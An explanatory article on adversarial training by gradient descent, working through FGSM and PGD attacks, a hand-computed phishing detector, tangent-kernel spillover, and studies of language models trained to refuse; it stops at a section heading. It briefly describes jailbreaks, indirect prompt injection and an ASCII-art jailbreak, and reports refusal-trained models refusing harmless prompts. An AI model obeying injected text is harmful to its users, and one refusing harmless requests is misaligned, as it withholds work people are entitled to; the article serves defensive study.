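# Adversarial training by gradient descent: how it changes a network's response to attacks, and its limits

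## What is an attack on a neural network, and what is adversarial training?

Adversarial training is a way to make a neural network harder to attack. The trainer takes inputs altered to make the network fail, pairs each with the correct output, and trains the network on those pairs, usually mixed with ordinary data. The method comes from image recognition, where researchers first tried it in 2013 and 2014. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counts it among the most promising defences for classifiers and also lists it as a measure against attacks on language models. It warns, however, that the method tends to lower accuracy.

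### The network and its loss

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. It multiplies the input values (such as the pixels of an image) by weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through simple nonlinear functions, and repeats this layer after layer. The final layer outputs raw scores called logits. A network that distinguishes two classes needs only one logit z, which the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts into a probability. A logit of 0 gives 50%, 1.5 gives 82%, and −1.5 gives 18%. A network with ten classes computes ten logits and converts them into ten probabilities that sum to one.

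Gradient descent trains the network by changing its weights in small steps that lower the loss. The loss is a number that is large when the network's output is far from the target output, which is the output the trainer wants on that input. For classification, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. At 82% the loss is 0.20, and at 18% it is 1.70.

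In many attacks, the attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to increase the same loss.

### What the attacker may do

A clean input is an ordinary input that no attacker has altered. In an evasion attack, as NIST defines it, the attacker modifies an input to an already trained network so that the output changes to something the attacker wants. The modified input is an adversarial example. (Attackers can also tamper with the training data, which goes by the name of poisoning. That is a separate problem.)

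Calling a network robust means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the architecture and weights and can compute gradients, whereas a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs. For images, researchers often limit the attacker with one number, ε, the most by which any single pixel may change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the allowed changes as a set S. Perfect robustness then means that the network gives the right label for x + δ, for every input x and every change δ in S.

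The choice of ε matters. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker may change each by more than 0.5, the attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey, and nobody could recover the label. Mądry and colleagues point this out about an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. The network cannot have been that robust, because the attack used in the test was too weak to find the grey image.

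Clean accuracy is the share of clean test inputs that the network gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right when a stated attack is applied to them. A better attack under the same threat model can lower this score but not raise it, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on what the network would achieve against the best possible attacker.

### Why small changes have large effects

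The standard explanation comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It starts from the simplest possible model, with a single layer:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Suppose the attacker wants to lower the logit z and may change each input by at most ε. The best attack lowers every input with a positive weight by ε and raises every input with a negative weight by ε. Each change then lowers z, so the total shift is ε × m × n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute value of the weights.

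Suppose an image has 100 by 100 grey pixels, so n = 10,000, the mean weight size is 0.01, and the attacker changes each pixel by 0.03 in the direction that lowers the logit. One pixel lowers the logit by only about 0.0003, but all 10,000 together lower it by 10,000 × 0.03 × 0.01 = 3. A logit of 1.5 therefore becomes −1.5. The probability of the correct class drops from 82% to 18% and the loss rises from 0.20 to 1.70, although no pixel has changed by more than 3% of its range.

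Random noise of the same size shifts the logit far less, because about half of the changes push it up and half push it down. If every weight has size exactly 0.01, the typical shift from random signs is ε × m × √n, or 0.03. That is a hundred times smaller than the attacker's shift, and the gap widens as the number of inputs grows.

Measurements on real networks fit this picture. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, worked with MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. For one network with two hidden layers of 100 units, an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel was enough to bring accuracy on the training images to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors at all on the same network. Even noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable left accuracy at 51% in another of their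 tests. (The 0% is there by construction, since they searched for each image until they found a change that flipped the label. The surprising part is how small the changes were.)

The arithmetic is exact only for a linear model, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks are close enough to linear for many small changes to add up in them too. They attribute this to designers building networks from nearly linear parts, which are easy to train. As evidence, they moved an image of the digit 4 along the attack direction, varying the step size, and plotted the ten logits. The logits changed in nearly straight segments, and the network kept giving wrong labels over a wide range of step sizes.

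This view differed from the earlier suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples sit in rare pockets, scattered densely among normal inputs as rational numbers are among the reals. If the direction of a perturbation matters rather than the exact point it reaches, it is easier to see why an attack built on one network often works on another. Szegedy and colleagues had already measured such transfer by splitting the MNIST training images into two halves and training a network on each. They built attacks on the first network and scaled them up to a distortion of 0.1. The second network misclassified 43% of the resulting images, compared with 2.7% of images with random noise of the same size. A black-box attacker can exploit this transfer by training a substitute network, attacking it, and sending the results to the real target.

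Mądry and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST without adversarial training, and it reached 99.2% accuracy on unmodified images. They then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack that changes every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. With ε = 0.3, accuracy fell to 6.4%, below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten digits.

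Even an ε of that order leaves MNIST digits legible, because nearly all their pixels are either ink or blank paper. Goodfellow and colleagues note that people have no difficulty reading digits altered by up to 0.25. At ε = 0.25, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, and its average confidence in those answers was 97.6%, so discarding the answers it was unsure of would not have caught these errors.

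### The idea of adversarial training and where it came from

Adversarial training adds attacked inputs to the training set. The trainer attacks the current network, pairs each attacked input with the correct output, and updates the weights by gradient descent to reduce the loss on that input. The old attacks then become less effective, so the trainer computes new ones against the updated weights and repeats the process throughout training. The resulting defence is entirely in the weights, so nothing extra has to run when the network is in use.

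Attacks on learned classifiers are older than deep learning. NIST traces early cases to theoretical work in 1988 and to spam filters in 2004, and credits two groups with independently finding gradient-based attacks in 2013. One group, Szegedy and colleagues, coined the term "adversarial examples" and also tried training on them. They kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced a random part of it with new ones, and mixed the pool into the MNIST training data. A small network trained this way had a test error below 1.2%. Networks of the same size had test errors of 1.6% with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and about 1.3% with dropout (switching off random units during training).

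Those are errors on clean digits, so the method had improved ordinary accuracy but had not yet been tested as a defence. The improvement appeared only when they attacked the outputs of each layer inside the network and trained the layers above on the results. Each example also required its own slow optimisation, which made larger experiments impractical.

Goodfellow and colleagues removed that obstacle with FGSM, which needs only one gradient computation per example. They trained on an equal mix of two losses:

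½ × (loss on the clean input) + ½ × (loss on the same input after an FGSM attack)

The attacks were recomputed against the network's current weights throughout training. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, the error rate on FGSM attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the trained network misclassified an attack, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

As a control, they also trained on random noise instead of attacks. Training with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel left the error under FGSM at 86.2%, and training with noise drawn uniformly from the range −ε to ε left it at 90.4%. Almost all of the benefit of adversarial training therefore came from the direction of the changes rather than their size, as expected from the linear argument.

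Even if near-linearity causes the weakness, more training of the same network can help, because the network is able to represent a less linear function. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that a purely linear model cannot be flat around each training point and still give different outputs at different points, but a network with a hidden layer can if the layer has enough units. Ordinary training does not find such a function because nothing in the ordinary loss favors flatness. Adding the attacked inputs to the loss does favor it, although gradient descent may still fail to reach such a function.

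The 17.9% needs some caution because Goodfellow and colleagues tested with the same kind of attack they trained on. Mądry and colleagues later trained an MNIST network against projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps instead of one, and tested it against more attacks. At ε = 0.3, the network's accuracy was 98.8% on clean images, 95.6% under FGSM, and 89.3% under the strongest version of PGD they ran, which used 100 steps and 20 random starting points per image. Testing with FGSM alone would have missed more than half of the errors that PGD found.

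### Three kinds of target output

People sometimes describe the aim of adversarial training as a "stronger response to attacks". This means something different for a classifier, a detector and a language model, because the trainer puts a different target output into the loss for each. The training procedure is otherwise much the same.

For a classifier, the target output on an attacked input is the correct label, so a stop sign with stickers on it should still be classified as a stop sign. The trainer wants the network to react less to the attack. In the worked example above, the attack moved the logit from 1.5 to −1.5. After successful training, the same attack might move it only to 1.0, which would leave the label unchanged. Robust accuracy is the natural measure of success.

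An attacker trying to evade a detector usually starts with something that should set it off, such as malware or a fake login page, and alters it until the detector's alarm score drops below the threshold. The target output for the altered input is the alarm, so a stronger response means a higher score. The alterations can be crude. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers looked at 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and identified 100 as adversarial. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. A detector trained only on attacks can reach a low loss by raising the alarm for everything, so the training data must also contain clean inputs whose target is no alarm.

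A language model's output is text, and the target output in adversarial training depends on the type of attack. In a jailbreak, the user words a request to get around the model's refusals, and the target output is a refusal. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in material that the model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page or an email. The trainer wants the model to finish the user's task as if the hidden instruction were not there, rather than refuse, because the user's request is legitimate. A stronger response to a jailbreak means a higher probability of refusing, while a stronger response to an injection means that the attacker's text has less influence on what the model does. For both, researchers often report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that make the model do what the attacker wants.

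Threat models are also harder to define for text than for images. Pixels vary continuously, so a limit of ε per pixel is easy to state and compute with, but words are discrete, and two prompts can look completely different and mean the same thing. NIST gives the example of an attack that spells out a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters. Chatbots that refused a request with the word in plain English supplied the harmful information when the picture replaced the word. No small ε describes that change, and it is not obvious what set of allowed changes a trainer should use instead.

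## How does one training step change the output on a known attack?

Once the trainer has an attacked input and its target output, the weight update is ordinary gradient descent. Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020), in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, write it as

new weights = old weights − η × (average gradient of the loss on the attacked inputs)

Here η is the step size, and the gradient lists how fast the loss changes with each weight. The step differs from normal training only in using x + δ as the input instead of x, so its effects, including unwanted effects on clean inputs, follow from how gradient descent works in general. Even a network with seven trained parameters shows most of these effects.

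### A detector small enough to work by hand

Suppose a detector of phishing emails reads two inputs. The first, x₁, is 1 if the email contains a link, and the second, x₂, is 1 if the link leads to a different address from the one shown. The known attack is an email with both features, (1, 1), and its target output is an alarm, t = 1. The clean input is an email with an honest link, (1, 0), and its target is no alarm, t = 0. (This detector is an invention for the sake of the arithmetic.)

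The detector has two hidden units. Each computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. This function is called ReLU.

h₁ = ReLU(1 × x₁ + 0 × x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(0.5 × x₁ + 1 × x₂)

z = −1 × h₁ + 0.5 × h₂ + b

The output bias b starts at zero, and training can change it. The hidden units have no biases. The sigmoid converts the logit z into a score p, and the detector raises the alarm when p is above 0.5.

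On the attack, h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 1.5, so z = −1 + 0.75 = −0.25 and p = 0.44. This is below the threshold, so the detector misses the attack. On the clean email, h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0.5, so z = −0.75 and p = 0.32, and the detector correctly lets it through.

### The backward pass

To raise the attack's score, the trainer needs the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described how to compute all of these derivatives in two passes. The forward pass is the calculation already described. The backward pass starts at the loss and applies the chain rule one layer at a time, reusing at each layer the results from the layer above.

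At the output, the cross-entropy loss for a target of 1 is −ln p, and its derivative with respect to p is −1/p. The derivative of the sigmoid is p(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives p − 1. The same calculation for a target of 0 gives p, so one formula covers both cases:

change in loss per unit of logit = p − t

This is the error signal. For the attack it is 0.44 − 1 = −0.56, and the minus sign means that a higher logit would lower the loss.

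Each output weight multiplies the output of one hidden unit, so its derivative is the error signal times that output. This gives −0.56 × 1 = −0.56 for the first weight and −0.56 × 1.5 = −0.84 for the second. The bias derivative is −0.56.

Multiplying the error signal by the output weights gives 0.56 for h₁ (−0.56 × −1) and −0.28 for h₂ (−0.56 × 0.5). A ReLU passes its value back unchanged if its sum was positive, as both were here, and otherwise passes back zero. The derivatives for the first-layer weights are these values times the inputs, which are both 1.

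With η = 0.5, the trainer subtracts half of each derivative from the weight:

| Weight | Before | Derivative of the loss | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ to output | −1 | −0.56 | −0.72 |
| h₂ to output | 0.5 | −0.84 | 0.92 |
| Output bias | 0 | −0.56 | 0.28 |
| x₁ to h₁ | 1 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| x₂ to h₁ | 0 | 0.56 | −0.28 |
| x₁ to h₂ | 0.5 | −0.28 | 0.64 |
| x₂ to h₂ | 1 | −0.28 | 1.14 |

The backward pass can also continue one layer further, to the inputs, where the derivatives are 0.42 for x₁ and −0.28 for x₂. An attacker using FGSM needs only the signs of these two numbers.

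With the new weights, the attack gives h₁ = 0.44 and h₂ = 1.78, so z = 1.61 and the score is 0.83. One step has turned a miss into a fairly confident alarm and reduced the loss on the attack from 0.83 to 0.18.

The clean email now gives h₁ = 0.72 and h₂ = 0.64, so z = 0.35 and its score is 0.59, which is a false alarm. The training step did not use the clean email, but it still raised that email's logit by 1.10, more than half the attack's increase of 1.86.

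The false alarm appears because both emails' logits rose, not because the detector became worse at telling them apart. The gap between the logits grew from 0.5 to 1.25, and with an alarm threshold of 0.7 the detector would again classify both emails correctly.

### The tangent kernel

The size of this side effect is predictable. Write z(x) for the logit on the training input x. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to any weight w is (p − t) × ∂z(x)/∂w, so gradient descent changes that weight by

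Δw = η × (t − p) × ∂z(x)/∂w

Now take any other input x′. If the weight changes are small, its logit changes by about the sum, over all weights, of ∂z(x′)/∂w × Δw. Substituting for Δw gives

change in z(x′) ≈ η × (t − p) × K(x′, x)

where K(x′, x) is the sum over all weights of ∂z(x′)/∂w × ∂z(x)/∂w. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced this quantity, usually shortened to tangent kernel. It is the inner product of two lists of derivatives, and it is large when the same weights affect both logits in the same direction.

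For the detector, with the weights in the same order as in the table, the derivatives of the logit before the step are:

- attack: 1, 1.5, 1, −1, −1, 0.5, 0.5
- clean email: 1, 0.5, 1, −1, 0, 0.5, 0

Multiplying each entry in the attack's list by itself and adding the products gives K = 6.75. Multiplying the matching entries of the attack's and the clean email's lists and adding those products gives K = 4. The rule predicts that the attack's logit rises by 0.5 × 0.56 × 6.75 = 1.90 and the clean email's by 0.5 × 0.56 × 4 = 1.12. The actual rises were 1.86 and 1.10.

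As the lists also show, the spillover comes from the five weights that affect both emails' logits. Only the two weights on x₂ affect the attack without affecting the clean email. Both emails contain a link, so the link (x₁) is no evidence of phishing, but the step adjusted the weights on x₁ as much as those on x₂ because both inputs were 1 in the training example.

Whether the spillover does harm depends on the targets. Applying the same approximation to the loss on x′, with score p′ and target t′, gives

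change in loss at x′ ≈ −η × (t − p) × (t′ − p′) × K(x′, x)

With a positive kernel, a step on one input helps another input that needs to move in the same direction and hurts one that needs to move in the opposite direction. In the detector, the attack needs a higher score and the clean email a lower one. In image classification, a stop sign and its attacked version have the same correct label, so a step on one often helps the other. Interference is more likely between an attacked stop sign and a clean image of some other sign that resembles it. The same thing happens without any attacker: a step that trains a network to label a handwritten 4 as a 4 can also raise the probability it gives to "4" for a 9. (How much clean accuracy adversarial training costs in practice is a matter for measurement.)

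### Adding the clean input to the step

The obvious response is to include the clean email in the training step, so that the trainer lowers the sum of the two losses. The error signal on the clean email is 0.32 − 0 = 0.32, and its tangent kernel with itself is 3.5. Each logit now receives two pushes:

- attack: 0.5 × (0.56 × 6.75 − 0.32 × 4) = +1.26
- clean email: 0.5 × (0.56 × 4 − 0.32 × 3.5) = +0.56

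The actual changes are +1.28 for the attack and +0.57 for the clean email, which bring their scores to 0.74 and 0.45. This time the clean email doesn't trigger a false alarm, but the response to the attack is less confident. The clean email's score still rises, although half of the step was meant to lower it. Its error was small because it started on the correct side, so the attack's upward effect on its score was larger than its own downward effect.

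Repeating the joint step changes this:

| Training | Score on the attack | Score on the clean email |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| One step on the attack only | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Two steps on the attack only | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| One joint step | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Two joint steps | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Five joint steps | 0.86 | 0.22 |

After the first joint step, the error on the attack has fallen to 0.26 and the error on the clean email has risen to 0.45. In the second step, the clean email's effect on its own score is therefore stronger than the attack's, so that score falls, while the attack's score hardly changes. From the third step onwards, the attack's score rises and the clean email's score falls. After five steps, the attack scores higher than it did after one step on the attack alone, and the clean email scores lower than it did before training.

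This is possible because the two lists of derivatives are not proportional, so some combinations of weight changes raise one logit and lower the other. In the detector, these combinations rely on changing the weights on x₂. Switching x₂ from 0 to 1 added 0.5 to the logit before training and adds 3.06 after five joint steps.

However, training separates the two logits more slowly than it moves them together. At the detector's starting weights, a pair of pushes that raises both logits can move them about twelve times as far as an equally strong pair that drives them apart. This ratio comes from the two eigenvalues of the two-by-two table of kernel values, 9.4 and 0.8. Jacot and colleagues found a wider gap on a batch of 512 MNIST digits. The largest eigenvalue was 0.0457, for a pattern that moves all outputs by almost the same amount, and the next was 0.00108, about 42 times smaller. Under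 the squared loss they analysed, training fits each pattern at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. If real detectors behave similarly, a general increase in alarms should appear early in training on attacks, and finer distinctions should appear later.

Real networks also have far more than two inputs that can require conflicting changes to the same weights. *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (2024) measures conflict partly by the cosine between the gradients of the clean loss and the attacked loss. A cosine of 1 means that reducing either loss by gradient descent changes the weights in the same direction, and −1 means that the directions are opposite. For the detector's first joint step, the cosine is −0.82, so the weight changes for the two emails are largely, but not completely, opposed.

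The trainer chooses the relative weight of the two gradients. In experiments for *ExGrad* (2026), accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose as the weight on the clean gradient fell from 0.1 to zero and then to −0.2. A negative weight subtracts the clean gradient from the update. *ExGrad* interprets the negative weight as choosing a different balance between clean and robust performance, and doesn't treat the result as evidence that learning from clean inputs is bad for robustness. Even with the negative weight, most updates had a positive component along the clean gradient, because the other gradients in the mix correlated with it.

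### Why the updates shrink

The error signal p − t is a factor in every derivative, so the whole update shrinks as the output approaches its target. In the detector, the first step on the attack alone raised its logit by 1.86, and a second such step raised it by only 0.61. Between the two steps, the error fell from 0.56 to 0.17, while the tangent kernel of the attack with itself barely changed, from 6.75 to 7.10.

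Repeated training on one attack therefore changes the network less and less. The updates never stop completely, because the network never produces a score of exactly 1, but most of the change happens while the attack still works. If the spillover from an attack pushes a clean input in the training data towards a false alarm, the error on that input grows, and so does its opposing effect on the weights. When the clean input is not in the training data, nothing directly opposes the spillover. After two steps on the attack alone, the clean email's score is 0.66 and still rising.

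The size of the update depends on the loss. Rumelhart and colleagues used half the squared difference between the output p and the target t instead of cross-entropy. With a sigmoid output, the error signal is then (p − t) × p(1 − p), which is small even when the network is confidently wrong. For an attack with a score of 0.01 and a target of 1, the error signal is −0.99 with cross-entropy and about −0.01 with the squared loss. Successful attacks often produce confident mistakes, so training with the squared loss would make very small updates on those inputs.

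### The same spillover in language models

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, used this kind of analysis to study how a training step on one example changes a language model's predictions on others. A language model has one logit for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so the tangent kernel for a pair of inputs becomes a matrix. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, writes the change in the log-probabilities at x′ as a product of three factors: the gap between the prediction and the target at x, which corresponds to p − t; the kernel; and a factor that accounts for the probabilities at x′ having to sum to one, so that raising one lowers others.

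That third factor has unexpected effects when training lowers the probability of an output instead of raising the probability of a target. Direct preference optimisation, for example, trains on pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. Ren and Sutherland describe a "squeezing effect" that helps explain why running this method for too long can make even the preferred responses less likely. So lowering the probability of a harmful answer does not have the same effect as raising the probability of a refusal.

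Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, found what looks like the detector's false alarm in models trained to refuse harmful requests. The requests were plain ones rather than jailbreaks, but the update is the same. They fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. After training, the two larger models refused more than 90% of harmful prompts, and the smallest more than 75%. But the models also refused over 20% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing one ordinary prompt about hurricanes reached roughly 10% during the early and middle parts of training.

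To find the cause, they estimated the tangent kernel between harmful prompts and three groups of 25 prompts each: harmful, harmless but suspicious-looking, and ordinary. The kernel values between the harmful and suspicious-looking prompts were high and stayed fairly stable throughout training. They concluded that refusals spread from one group to the other as long as this similarity lasts.

The evidence has some gaps. The analysis covered only the first token of the response, approximated the kernel because the full calculation was too large, and reported the overall size of the kernel matrix, which measures how strongly one prompt can affect another but not in which direction. A better test is to reduce the similarity between the two groups of prompts and measure the effect. Lu and colleagues added a stage before refusal training that pushes the model's internal representations of the two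 groups apart, and they report fewer needless refusals with little loss of safety.

They also call the spillover inevitable while the kernel stays high and stable, which seems too strong as a general claim. In the detector, the kernel between the two emails was still 3.96 after the first joint step, almost unchanged from 4, yet the clean email's score fell in the next step. A high kernel value makes two inputs hard to separate, but training on the clean input as well can still separate them. The 20,000 ordinary instructions in their training data were not chosen to resemble harmful ones, so they probably provided little of this training for the harmless prompts that most needed it. One way to provide it is to mix in suspicious-looking prompts with helpful answers.

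### Where the approximation fails

The first-order rule ignores the effect of changing several weights at once. For the detector, the exact result is easy to write down. With s = η × (t − p), the step on the attack alone changes the two logits by

- attack: 6.75s − 0.5s²
- clean email: 4s − 0.25s²

The rule keeps only the first term of each. At η = 0.5, s is 0.28 and the second terms are tiny. Halving the step size divides the error by about four, as expected from a squared term.

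Larger steps can also switch hidden units off. Above η = 0.89, the weighted sum in the first hidden unit becomes negative on the attack, so the formula for the attack no longer holds. At η = 2, the unit is off for both emails. The rule then predicts rises of 7.59 and 4.50, while the actual rises are 7.11 and 4.20. These errors are still modest, but the unit now has zero gradient on both emails, so further training on these two inputs will never turn it back on.

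The approximation is much worse for probabilities than for logits. Ren's version of the rule predicts changes in log-probability. For the attack at η = 0.5, it predicts that the log-probability of an alarm will rise by 1.07, which is impossible because it would take the probability above 1. The actual rise is 0.64. The rule extrapolates from the initial rate of increase, but the log-probability flattens out as the probability approaches 1. Fine-tuning usually takes much smaller steps, so the problem is less severe.

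Over many steps, the kernel changes. Jacot and colleagues proved that it stays constant during training, but only in the limit of infinitely wide layers and for smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. In their experiments, which did use ReLU, they trained four-layer networks for 200 steps. The kernel grew noticeably in networks with 500 units per layer and stayed almost fixed in networks with 10,000. A larger kernel has the same effect as a larger step size, so predictions from the starting kernel would have underestimated the change in the narrower networks' outputs.

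Adversarial training may add to this drift. A theorem in *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) implies that adversarial training shifts the kernel on clean inputs, and that larger perturbations shift it more. The proof needs strong assumptions about the perturbation, which in real training depends on the input, the weights and the loss. The theorem is suggestive, but hardly enough to predict how a particular network will behave.

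The rule describes plain gradient descent, but most modern training uses momentum or methods such as Adam, which rescales the step for each weight. Momentum carries part of the update from an attack into later steps on other inputs. For Adam, the inner product that defines the kernel would have to count some weights more than others.

Finally, the rule predicts the logit on a fixed input. The attacker can choose a different alteration, which may work better once the weights have changed. The email (1, 1) may score 0.83, but another allowed version might score lower.

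## How are the attacks used in training found?

For images, the trainer finds them by climbing the same loss that training descends. As in the phishing detector, one backward pass can give the derivatives of the loss for both the weights and the inputs. Gradient descent uses the derivatives for the weights to lower the loss, and an attack uses the derivatives for the inputs to raise it. (Text needs other methods, because nobody can change a word by a small amount.)

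### FGSM: one step

FGSM computes the input gradient once and moves every component of the input by the full ε:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL)

Here ∇ₓL is the list of derivatives of the loss L with respect to the inputs, and the sign function keeps only whether each one is positive or negative. Their sizes don't matter because the limit ε applies to each component separately, so changing one pixel by less than ε doesn't allow a larger change to another.

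In the phishing detector, the derivatives at the known attack (1, 1) were 0.42 for x₁ and −0.28 for x₂ before training. Suppose these inputs could vary continuously, as pixels do, and ε = 0.2. FGSM then changes (1, 1) to (1.2, 0.8). If the loss were a linear function of the inputs, it would rise by 0.2 × (0.42 + 0.28) = 0.14. It actually rises by 0.15, from 0.83 to 0.97.

### Logistic regression, where one step is exact

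Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is exactly the best possible attack on logistic regression, the single-layer model from the first section with logit w·x + b. With labels y = +1 and y = −1, the margin is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the answer is right, and the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + exp(−margin)).

The best attack on this model lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, so the worst-case loss is

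log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

For a linear classifier with weights w = (2, −1) and bias b = 0, the input x = (1, 0.5) with label y = +1 has a margin of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and a logistic loss of 0.20. With ε = 0.25, FGSM lowers x₁ and raises x₂ by 0.25 each, giving (0.75, 0.75). This reduces the margin by 0.25 × (2 + 1) = 0.75, from 1.5 to 0.75, and raises the loss to 0.39.

(The formula printed in Goodfellow and colleagues' paper multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by y as well, so it holds only for y = +1. If the label in this example were −1, the clean loss would be 1.70 and the true worst case 2.35, but the printed formula gives 1.14, as if the attack had helped the classifier.)

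Because the worst case has a formula, the effect of training on it is easy to see. If m′ is the margin after the attack, and σ is the sigmoid, a gradient descent step changes the weights by

Δw = η × σ(−m′) × (y x − ε sign(w))

The first term in the last bracket is the ordinary update for a clean input. The second pulls every weight towards zero by the same amount. In the example with η = 0.5, an ordinary step on the clean input takes the weights to (2.09, −0.95), which increases ‖w‖₁ from 3 to 3.05. A step on the attacked input takes them to (2.12, −0.88), which leaves ‖w‖₁ at 3. The worst-case loss falls from 0.39 to 0.33 after the ordinary step and to 0.29 after the adversarial one. (Part of the difference comes from the larger error signal on the attacked input, 0.32 instead of 0.18.)

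This pull towards zero resembles L1 weight decay, a standard penalty on ‖w‖₁. Unlike weight decay, it almost stops once the margin under attack is large, because σ(−m′) is then close to zero. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the difference in deeper networks on MNIST. Adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well, but L1 weight decay on the first layer kept training error above 5%, even with a coefficient of only 0.0025.

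Logistic regression is vulnerable to FGSM. A classifier trained to tell 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean digits and 99% under FGSM with ε = 0.25.

### PGD: many small steps

In a deeper network the gradient changes as the input moves, so the direction that FGSM computes at the clean input may be a poor guide by the time the input has moved by ε. PGD takes K smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each one:

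δ ← clip(δ + α × sign(∇ₓL(x + δ)), −ε, ε)

The clipping is the projection in the method's name. It resets any component of δ that exceeds ε to the limit, and the trainer usually also keeps each pixel within its valid range. The projection depends on the threat model. Goodwin and colleagues limit the Euclidean length of δ instead of the change to each pixel, so they step along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and shrink δ whenever it becomes longer than ε.

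Mądry and colleagues start δ at a random point in the allowed region. On MNIST they take 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3, which is more than enough to move δ from the centre of the region to its edge. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, they take 7 steps of 2 with ε = 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. In repeated PGD runs, the loss levelled off after a few steps. During training they run PGD from only one starting point each time an image comes up, because the image gets a new random start the next time.

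### The training loop

Mądry and colleagues write the aim of adversarial training as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

minimise over the weights: the average over the training data of [the maximum over δ in S of L(x + δ, y)]

PGD approximates the inner maximum, and gradient descent works on the outer minimum. The whole procedure is:

1. Take a batch of clean inputs with their target outputs.
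2. Give each input a random starting change δ within the allowed region.
3. Holding the weights fixed, run x + δ forward through the network and run the loss backward to the input.
4. Move δ by α in the direction that raises the loss, and project it back into the allowed region.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until δ has taken K steps.
6. Run the final x + δ forward and backward once more, this time to get the gradient for the weights, and update the weights to lower the loss.
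7. Discard the attacks and take the next batch.

This is FGSM training when K = 1, α = ε and there is no random start. Mądry and colleagues train only on the attacked inputs, while Goodfellow and colleagues give half the weight to the loss on clean inputs.

In step 6, the trainer treats δ as a constant, although changing the weights would also change the best attack. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the gradient can't account for this with FGSM, because the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined. They also tried differentiable attacks, such as rotating the input slightly towards the gradient, so that the update could account for how the attack would change. These gave a much smaller improvement on clean data than FGSM did, perhaps because the attacks were easier to resist.

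### Why the trainer recomputes the attacks

Adversarial training computes new attacks as the network changes, although attacking the network once and training on the stored results would take much less computation. A low loss on stored attacks means only that the network handles those particular points in the allowed region. As the network fits them, the updates shrink, and training then does nothing to lower the loss at other points the attacker could choose.

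Even one training step can change which attack is best. After the detector's first step on the attack (1, 1), the input derivatives of the loss are about −0.01 for x₁ and −0.21 for x₂. The sign for x₁ has flipped, so FGSM would now lower both inputs instead of raising x₁. With ε = 0.2, the old alteration lowers the new detector's logit by 0.24 and the new one lowers it by 0.27, which is a small gap, but after only one step on two inputs.

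The gap can become very large over a full training run. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, trained with PGD, classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. Seven-step PGD attacks computed on a copy of the network trained only on clean images reduced its accuracy to 86.0%. The same kind of attack computed on the PGD-trained network's own weights reduced it to 50.0%. This suggests that attacks saved before training would soon have been almost as easy to classify as clean images, though the experiment didn't test training on a fixed store of attacks.

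### What FGSM training did on MNIST

In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, FGSM training cut a network's error on FGSM attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training on random noise hardly helped. They describe adversarial training as a way of picking out the few hard cases among all the noisy versions of an image.

Clean error also improved, from 0.94% to 0.84%. Then they enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. They decided when to stop training by the error on attacked validation images, which was still falling after the clean error had levelled off. The larger network had a clean error of 1.14% without adversarial training and 0.78% with it, averaged over five runs.

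They report the 17.9% after this change and say only that the 89.4% came from the "same kind of model", so the two networks may differ in size. Size seems unlikely to explain much of a drop this large.

The 17.9% also understates how vulnerable the network was, even to one-step attacks. FGSM attacks computed on the original network and transferred to the adversarially trained one caused 19.6% errors, slightly more than attacks computed on the trained network's own weights. Both sets of attacks stay within the same ε, so FGSM on the trained network must have missed some alterations that work. Networks trained on one-step attacks can have far higher error rates than this against multi-step attacks.

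### What the attacks cost

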